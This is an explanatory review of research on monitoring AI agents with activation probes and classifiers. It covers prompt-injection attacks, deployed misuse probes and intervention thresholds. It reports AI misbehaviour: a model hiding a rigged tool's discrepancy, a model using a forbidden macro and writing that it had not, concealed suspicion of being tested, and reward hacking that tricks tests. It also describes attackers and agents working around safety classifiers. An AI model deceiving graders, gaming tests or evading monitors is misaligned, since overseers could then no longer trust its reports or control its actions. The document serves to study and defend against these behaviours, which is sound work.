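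The outcome became more predictable as the agent reasoned. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved about a third of the uncertainty present when the agent read the attack, and the first 70% resolved about three-fifths. The best monitor in the study used the compute-intensive method of running four continuations of the agent from the current point, and had a strong language model judge the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, its AUROC was within 0.04 of the highest that Jia and colleagues estimated to be possible at each point.

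The labels are also unreliable because outcomes are partly random. With reasoning on, two runs from the same situation had the same outcome 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and tasks.

Raghav's probe for leaked secrets shows that a useful warning may come only just before the leak. Trained on five scenarios and tested on a sixth, the probe predicted whether the next output would reveal the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC fell to 0.75 for the output after that, and to 0.53 for whether the model would ever reveal the secret. A text classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.93 on the next output, so most of the warning was available without reading the model's activations.

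The probe also flagged at least 97% of disclosures that came right after the agent read the secret, including those the operator allowed. It mostly predicted upcoming disclosures rather than upcoming rule violations. A mail agent's monitor with the same fault would flag an email the user had approved.

Researchers can miss how little advance warning a monitor gives if they score all its predictions together. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, no better than guessing.

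### Mistaken tool calls under attack

A company could instead train a probe on ordinary mistakes, which are easier to collect than successful attacks, and hope that it also detects the wrong actions of an agent under attack. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 18 models and found them effective at detecting ordinary mistakes, even calls in which an argument had the right type but the wrong value. The probes could also detect kinds of error absent from their training data.

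Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested whether this extends to attacks. They trained probes on AgentDojo runs without attacks, then tested them on new tasks with and without attacks. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token before the tool call. For comparison, they measured the model's uncertainty about the call's tokens using entropy, which is high when the model gives many tokens similar probabilities. The table gives the probe's AUROC first and entropy's second.

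| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.711 / 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.642 / 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.431 / 0.758 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy did better than the probe in all twelve comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. In that case, the probe ranked correct calls as riskier than mistaken ones more often than not, and two other simple uncertainty measures also did better than the probe.

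The attacks explain only part of the probes' weakness. Even without an attack, the Qwen2.5-7B probe did much worse than entropy, and prompt injection did not weaken it further. The researchers had 1,027 training examples across the three models, usually trained a separate probe for each step of a task, and read only the last layer. Yeats and colleagues, who drew on 35,000 tool calls from one of their two sources, found that the choice of layer mattered. A better-trained probe might have done better under attack as well.

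The comparison also measures entropy later, because the model has to write the call before anyone can measure its uncertainty about it. This delay matters little for a monitor that checks each call before the software carries it out. But the labels in this test record only whether a call was correct for the task, so neither score shows how well a monitor would distinguish a harmful call from an ordinary mistake.

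## Interrupting agents that are predicted to fail

An alarm's usefulness depends on what happens after it, which Gao did not measure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) let a monitor interrupt working agents and counted how many tasks the agents then completed. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a small language model that reads the agent's text rather than its activations and predicts whether the agent will fail its task, not whether it will do harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about activation probes, but it shows the possible downsides of acting on a prediction.

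### Good predictions and worse results

The researchers trained the critic on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, using the outcome of each run as the label. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks that were not in the training data. They then tested it on three agents and three benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains research tasks for an assistant with web access and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

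Whenever the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the agent might be about to fail. The system could interrupt up to three times per task. The researchers tested each response with both the critic's raw scores and recalibrated ones, for four variants in total.

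| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
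| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant raised any agent's success rate. MiniMax lost 30 percentage points on GAIA even with the least harmful variant. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it already failed 94% of tasks. That gain is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. GAIA has only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be noise, but MiniMax's losses are too large to be explained that way.

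Many of the interrupted agents already had the right answer. When asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, so the agent started a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Without the interruptions, agents would have solved every HotPotQA task they lost this way within their first two steps. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

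The critic's AUROC for the Qwen agent was 0.98, but AUROC does not measure how often the critic flagged runs that were going well. In one pass through HotPotQA, Qwen solved 58 of 100 tasks without interruptions. With the critic on, 78 of the 100 tasks reached the limit of three interruptions, so at least 36 of those 58 solved tasks must have reached it.

Part of the explanation may be that some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can reach a high AUROC by giving high scores to tasks that usually fail, even if it can't tell successful runs from failed ones on the same task. The critic's 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks. The critic's choice of when to interrupt also added little. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic, 49% when the system interrupted equally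 often at random, and 53% when it interrupted only after the fifth step. But on ALFWorld, undoing only later steps lowered Qwen's success from 5.8% to 4.3%.

### When an interruption helps

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without interruptions. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is

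p·r − (1 − p)·d

Interruptions help when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so the condition is

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r = 0.12 and d = 0.56 for Qwen. At these rates, interruptions help only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of its tasks, and it failed 89%. Out of 100 such tasks, interruptions would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and ruin about 6.2 of the 11 successes, raising the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

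The gain they measured in the pilot, 4.7 points, agrees with the rule but isn't evidence for it, because they calculated r and d from the same runs. The full set of 202 tasks is a better test. Qwen failed 94.2% of those tasks, and at that failure rate the pilot's values of r and d correctly predict a gain but overestimate its size. They imply about 8 points, while the four variants gained between 1.1 and 2.8. The pilot also provided very little data for estimating d, since an agent that solves 11% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes per run to disrupt.

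The rates also seem to depend heavily on the task. Vasudev and colleagues report a disruption rate of 35% for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA. But MiniMax's success rate on GAIA fell from 46.7% to 16.7%, which means it lost at least 64% of the tasks it would have solved. The same calculation for HotPotQA gives at least 40%. The reported 35% is below both minimums and so is inconsistent with them. A company should therefore measure r and d on its own agent and tasks instead of relying on published values.

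d depends on both the critic's accuracy and how the agent responds to being interrupted, so Vasudev and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less. If the critic flags a share f of the runs that would succeed, and interruption turns a share k of those into failures, then d = f·k. A perfect critic would make f zero and remove these losses, but it could not rescue many more failures. If the critic had interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA.

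Letting the agent finish two attempts and having a perfect judge choose the better one would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that retrying after an agent had finished worked better than interrupting it midway. But retrying is only an option when the first attempt has no lasting effects, unlike a task such as emailing invoices.

### Predicting whether the response will help

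Two runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents to the same point in an ALFWorld task, then compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among points where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46%, and quitting was best in 48% because even the expert could no longer succeed. Recalibrating the predicted chance of failure doesn't help, since it leaves the cases in the same order.

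They then trained a controller on the outcomes of all three options and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked. The controller handed over 35% of tasks, and the overall success rate was 45%. A controller that relied on the predicted chance of failure handed over 48% of tasks, and the overall success rate was 37%. Handing over every task resulted in a 40% success rate.

Stopping a run that can't be rescued saves computation. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes on activations to predict failure after each of the agent's first six rounds. In a crafting game, stopping the flagged runs saved 60.2% of the tokens when the researchers accepted losing about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, and 45.0% when they accepted losing 5%. The probes worked better than a monitor that used simple measures of the agent's behaviour. This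 is the closest activation-based counterpart to the critic, but it succeeds at an easier task, because the agent doesn't have to recover. Restarting is less certain to help, since the second attempt may also have poor odds and gets only the remaining budget (*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, 2026).

### How likely harm has to be

Stopping a harmful action differs from rescuing a failing task because it can succeed even if the agent never finishes its work. A monitor that blocks the email with the invoices prevents the leak either way. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how the damage from a wrong stop compares with the harm the action would cause.

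Suppose a wrong stop costs c, a missed harmful action costs H, and the chance that this action is harmful is q. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not stopping has an expected cost of qH. Stopping is cheaper when qH > (1 − q)c, which rearranges to

q > c / (c + H)

This rule has the same form as the rule for interruptions, with d in place of c and r in place of H. *Removable Defects* (2026) credits the idea to Chow, who published it in 1957 and 1970, and stresses that the threshold has to fall as the stakes rise. If a wrong stop costs $5, a company should stop an action that could do $500 of damage when the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. For damage of $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%.

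In the base-rate example from the first section, 70 of 10,069 alarms were right, or 0.7%. Stopping the agent at every alarm would prevent 70 harmful actions and wrongly stop 9,999 harmless ones, so it pays if

H > (9,999 / 70)c ≈ 143c

A leaked customer database probably meets this condition, while a badly worded email to a colleague probably doesn't. The 0.7% is also an average, so the alarms with the highest scores may be right much more often, and the company could stop the agent only for those. It would need to know how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare.

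Raghav's secret-keeping test shows how much the best threshold depends on how common leaks are. The test included 38 conversations with a leak and 51 without. If every alarm ended the conversation, the lenient threshold would stop at least 31 of the leaks and 30 of the harmless conversations. The strict one would stop 10 leaks and two or three harmless conversations. The lenient threshold would therefore prevent 21 more leaks but wrongly stop about 27 more harmless conversations, so it is the better choice if a leak is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong stop. But if only one conversation in 1,000 would end in a leak, the same detection and false-alarm rates make the strict threshold better unless a leak is nearly 1,000 times as bad.

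### What each response costs

The calculation so far treats c as fixed, but a company can lower it by choosing a milder response. The costs in the first column of figures below are invented. The last column multiplies them by 143 to give the cost that the harm must exceed for the response to be worthwhile when 0.7% of alarms are right, assuming the response always prevents the harm.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Harm must cost more than |
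|---|---|---|
| Log it for later | $0.001 | Comes too late for this action |
| Run a slower automated check | $0.01 | $1.43 |
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | $0.10 | $14.30 |
| Pause until a person decides | $5 | $715 |
| End the task | $60 | $8,580 |

A check or a pause uses the same resources whether the alarm is right or wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a slightly different threshold for this case, c/H. Because these alarms are so rarely right, using it only changes 143 to 144.

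Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not activations. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. If each wrong block ended the session instead, and the errors were independent, a session with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of ending unnecessarily. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system calls a person, because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be trying to get around the classifier.

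Asking a person costs more, and it doesn't reliably prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid software testers saw one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this fatigue in its model of review, so the best threshold depends on how many cases reviewers have already seen. If a response prevents only a share e of the harm, eH replaces H in the rule. If e is 13.6%, the break-even harm for the $5 pause rises from $715 to about $5,300. People who see only flagged actions may pay more attention than these testers, who saw mostly routine requests on a project that wasn't theirs.

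The same alarm can also help or harm, depending on the response. In *CURA*, an agent fully solved 80.3% of its computer tasks, and handing flagged tasks to a version with a stronger planning model raised the share to 84.5%. Ending every flagged run would have lowered it, because some runs that were going to succeed also raised alarms. A milder response isn't always enough. For robots, *RESCUE* (2026) found that changing the response could improve the outcome, but in its two main tests with capable robots, none of the monitors was shown to do better overall than never intervening.

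### Actions that nobody can undo

If someone can easily undo an action, missing it does little harm, and the company can log the alarm and look at it later. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring the earlier state: a complete record of that state exists, the person or agent doing the repair already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Forwarding the invoices fails the third condition as soon as the email arrives, and deleting the sent message afterwards doesn't change what the attacker knows.

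A draft classification sorts 536 tools that agents can call into five classes and puts 115 of them, or 21%, in the class whose effects are hardest to reverse. When one author reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. Merging the versions kept the later edit, but when both edits changed the same text, someone had to resolve the conflict. A company that relies on backups therefore has to notice a harmful edit before other people build on it.

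For actions in the hardest class, the company can require approval without predicting anything. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of an older Claude model. The rule required approval before actions that are hard to reverse, including any that could send data to an unapproved destination after the agent had read something. It would have paused all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. It would also have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless task, and people who face that many requests may soon approve them without reading them. An activation monitor could help by showing which requests need a careful look, as long as its score arrives before the action runs.

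## Monitors that read activations in deployed models

Most of the activation monitors described so far ran only in experiments. A company that serves a model to the public has to check every exchange while users wait, so a monitor's cost and the delay it adds matter as well as its accuracy.

Three companies have described probes designed to monitor deployed models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in public versions of Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam.

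| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Requests for cyberattacks, and the model's help with them |
| Activations | All layers | One middle layer | One layer |
| Time of reading | While the model responds | Before the model responds | At every token of the conversation |
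| Training labels | One per exchange | One per prompt | One per chunk of conversation |

All three are meant to catch people who misuse a model, not a model that misbehaves by itself.

### Finding a request in a long prompt

Google DeepMind's probes give each prompt one score. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the examples, including legitimate questions that resemble attacks.

The simplest probes average their scores over all tokens, so they tend to miss a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt. Suppose 30 harmful tokens score +10 each, and the other 899,970 tokens score −1. The average is −0.9996, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. In tests with attacks hidden in very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them. The probe the researchers selected missed 3%. It takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest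 one. Keeping the highest score also gives a long prompt more chances to raise a false alarm, just as a long task gives an agent's monitor more chances to raise one. One variant flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

The researchers set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, and false alarms on legitimate security questions counted less than half as much as missed attacks. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions for spotting attacks.

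| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

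The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models in the comparison. But it missed about twice as many of the disguised and gradual attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### A first check that can afford false alarms

Some attacks can be recognised only once the model starts to respond. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scatter a question across pieces of code, or have the model answer in riddles that look harmless without the question. Anthropic's system therefore evaluates the response together with the prompt.

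The system works in two stages. A linear probe scores the activations at each token as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with nearly equal weights, to decide whether to refuse.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on the scores. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged about 50 (0.05%) for refusal. If the system refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would block all 5,500.

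A harmless exchange ends in a refusal only if it gets past both stages. If the probe flags a share f₁ of harmless exchanges, and the second stage refuses a share f₂ of those, the false-alarm rate of the whole system is

f₁ × f₂

Since nearly all traffic is harmless, f₁ is about 5.5% here and f₂ is at most about 0.9%, which gives 0.05%. Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the probe flags a share d₁ of harmful exchanges and the second stage refuses a share d₂ of those, the system catches d₁ × d₂, which can't be more than the probe flags. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to let very few attacks through, and the second stage clears most of the resulting false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues recommended using their probes in this way.

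The design also saves money. An earlier version used a small language model for the first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second model, and sent about 10% of traffic on for review. If running the second model on all traffic costs 1, that version costs

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

A linear probe needs almost no compute, so a system that uses one and reviews 5.5% of traffic has a relative compute use of about 0.055, or an eighth as much. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with their first system that ran one large classifier on every exchange, though part of that comes from newer models and better engineering.

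The shadow deployment can't show how many attacks the system catches, because nobody knew which exchanges were harmful. To estimate that, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. One success is too few to rank the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, though they call this result the strongest. If the new system were as vulnerable as the earlier two-stage version, the attackers would still have found one such method or none about half the time. Still, the result suggests that the large saving in computation didn't seriously weaken the defence.

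Google DeepMind tested a different way to combine an activation monitor with a language model. The system accepted prompts whose activation scores fell below a lower threshold, flagged those above a higher one, and sent only the rest to the language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these figures is large.

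### A probe that learns to wait

Anthropic labels whole exchanges in its training data, but its probe has to score each token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences, then one turns to weapons and the other stays harmless. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because half of the exchanges that begin this way end badly. Cunningham and colleagues treat that as a mistake, since nothing harmful has happened yet. For anticipatory monitoring, however, 0.5 would be correct, because it is the fraction of harmful continuations researchers would find by resampling many times from the end of the opening.

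To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the training loss at each token by

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Take a harmful exchange with a raw score of −4 in the opening and +3 later on. The losses at these two points are 4.02 and 0.05. Their plain average is 2.03, which would push the probe to raise its score for the opening. The weights are about 0.001 and 0.999, so the weighted loss is only 0.05, and the probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless.

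If the same two scores occurred in a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be 3.05, twice the plain average, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. Training therefore penalises the probe for warning at the start of an exchange that might still end harmlessly. This suits a system that must avoid interrupting ordinary users, but the probe learns to recognise harm in progress instead of forecasting it.

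### Labelling a chunk instead of a tool call

The Iris training data has finer labels. A language model first divides each recorded conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation. A language-model judge then labels the chunks by answering a fixed set of policy questions about each one, using the conversation up to that point. If the answers leave it unclear whether a chunk is harmful, the chunk gets no label. The training set contains just over a million labelled chunks.

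A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that leads to it. In one simulated conversation, a user presents destroying a billing system as routine work and asks the agent to overwrite the system's ledger with random data. The agent reasons about permissions and the order of the steps, then writes the command. The probe flagged the request and the chunk containing both the reasoning and the command.

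When the whole chunk is labeled harmful, an alarm during the reasoning before the command counts as a correct detection. If only the command were labeled harmful, it would count as a false positive, and training would teach the probe not to respond until the command appeared. Chunk labels also let the score fall again when the model refuses, because the refusal gets its own harmless label.

Alfano and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by training otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one per conversation. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, and chance is again 0.5. In one comparison, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.863 at finding harmful assistance, compared with 0.614 for the one trained on conversation labels. Conversation labels did slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained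 any harm, at 0.958 compared with 0.947.

An alarm anywhere in a harmful chunk gets the same credit, which is a drawback for measuring early warning. An alarm 300 tokens before the command counts as much as one on the command's last token.

### What the 93.1% measures

Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in their validation data raised an alarm. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

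| | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, which accounts for some of its lead. It still did better at equal false-alarm rates, with a restricted AUROC of 0.884 against 0.781. The two monitors detected almost the same share of whole conversations, so a company that ends a conversation at the first alarm would gain much less than the 20-point gap suggests. The gap matters more to a company that wants to steer the model only at the harmful moments.

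Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks came from conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in those conversations, but only 0.8% in conversations that were harmless throughout. The researchers inspected some of the flagged chunks and found that many looked harmful, so the judge had probably mislabelled them.

This comparison doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text. The judge saw only text, so everything it labelled was recognisable from the text. Kimi K3 had only written instructions, whereas the probe was trained on a million of the judge's labels. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. On a test of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors also did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

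The false alarm rate also varied widely with the kind of traffic. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection.

### How early the alarms come

None of the three studies measures how many tokens or seconds pass between an alarm and a harmful action. Alfano and colleagues come closest, having tallied when the first alarm came in 2,828 conversations that contained harm.

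| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In about a third of these conversations, the probe had raised no alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk. The 93.1% figure covers all harmful chunks, including later ones in conversations where the harm is already obvious, so it overstates how often the probe catches harm when it first appears. The 279 early alarms may not be forecasts, because some could be false alarms and others could be responses to harm that the judge missed.

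In a test that looks more like early warning, Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of them (91%) before Beam began its answer, and another 24 during the answer. A company could have stopped most of these answers before the user saw any text. But by then the probe had processed activations from both the user's request and Beam's reasoning, so it may have detected only that the request was harmful. To show that the probe predicted that Beam would comply, the researchers would have to compare these attacks with harmful requests that Beam was about to refuse. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

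Of the three systems, Google DeepMind's detects harmful requests, and Anthropic's detects harmful exchanges as they unfold. The Iris probe does both, and it can raise an alarm while the model is reasoning, before a harmful tool call. These early alarms come closest to predicting an action, although the reasoning may already state the plan in words.

A monitor can often catch misuse by recognizing the harmful request, which usually comes before the harmful answer. A model's own misconduct may involve no such request. When an agent cheats on a task or hides a mistake, the user has asked for something ordinary, so there is no harmful request for a probe trained on weapons or cyberattack requests to detect. Alfano and colleagues say they tested only misuse by users, and that how well their probe would work on a model that tries to evade it remains an open question.

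### Waiting for the score

To be useful, a score must also reach the software running the model in time. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a program that runs probes on live traffic in two ways. An inline probe makes the model wait for its result and can stop the response. An asynchronous probe works through a queue beside the model, so it adds no delay but can only observe.

Even an inline probe may act slightly late. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, processes many users' requests together and finishes the current step before it checks for cancellations. Khatri therefore expects at least one extra token after an alarm. This is a minor problem for tool calls, because a company can hold the finished call until the last score arrives. The software for the Iris probe similarly holds text tokens until their scores arrive.

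The probe's arithmetic is negligible, at about 690,000 operations per token compared with roughly 46 billion for Beam. Moving the activations and waiting for the scores slow the system more. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's four graphics processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because the system used five processors instead of four.

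### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its labels describe, so it may miss a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no labels for the behaviour in question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, measured as

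1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. Training starts from summaries written by Claude, which helps keep the explanations readable, but it doesn't check whether the explanations are true.

Some explanations reveal what the model will write later. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the carrot couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the explanation's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In five conversations where an early version of the model answered an English prompt in another language, the explanations named that language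 well before the answer began. The researchers chose these conversations because the switch had happened, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A monitor checking for signs of deception would have given no advance warning.

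The method can also find things that the model's text leaves out. Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. The explanations described a way to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in writing. In a broader study of Opus 4.6, on ten of 16 tests, explanations from more than 5% of transcripts suggested that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. This is better evidence than the Iris comparison that activations can show something the written text doesn't, although suspecting a test is not an action.

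The explanations also contain many false statements, and some quote sentences that were never in the prompt. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and so are statements that recur over several tokens. But the researchers could establish this only by checking statements about the text, and nobody can check statements about what the model suspects or intends in the same way.

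The other obstacle is compute. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every activation from one layer in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. For the study of test awareness, the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript. If a sign of misconduct appears at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 misses it 61% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, sampled explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did. A probe that takes little compute could perhaps select which activations to translate, just as it selects exchanges for a larger classifier.

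Anthropic used the method in its pre-deployment audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that researchers increasingly need to study models' internal workings to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in deployment as well as in training. Lindsey is concerned that models are becoming able to do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make text-only monitors less reliable and activation monitors more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

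## Reward hacking: warning signs and what training does to them

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the share of tests passed, the model can raise it by solving the problem or by tricking the tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to sort a list but returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so the tests pass even though the list is still unsorted.

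Screening requests can't catch such a cheat, and reading the chain of thought may not either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that models can omit or disguise a hack in their written reasoning even when training doesn't reward concealment.

### Catching the cheat while the model writes it

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns of at most 600 tokens each and saw test results between turns. Its instructions permitted shortcuts because the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts under neutral instructions. The researchers trained probes on the activations the model computed while writing its last turn. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem, so a probe could not score well just by recognising which problems invite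 cheating.

At the end of the turn, the best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.987. A text comparator given 22 simple features of the finished files scored 0.985, so by then the activations alone offered almost no advantage. Combining the activations with the file features raised the AUROC to 0.997.

The probe also worked on unfinished turns, with an AUROC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through. It scored 0.716 a quarter of the way through turns on problems where the model could not edit the tests. But the model may already have started writing the cheat by these points, and Jiang and colleagues say their results don't establish that the probe detects a cheat before the model acts.

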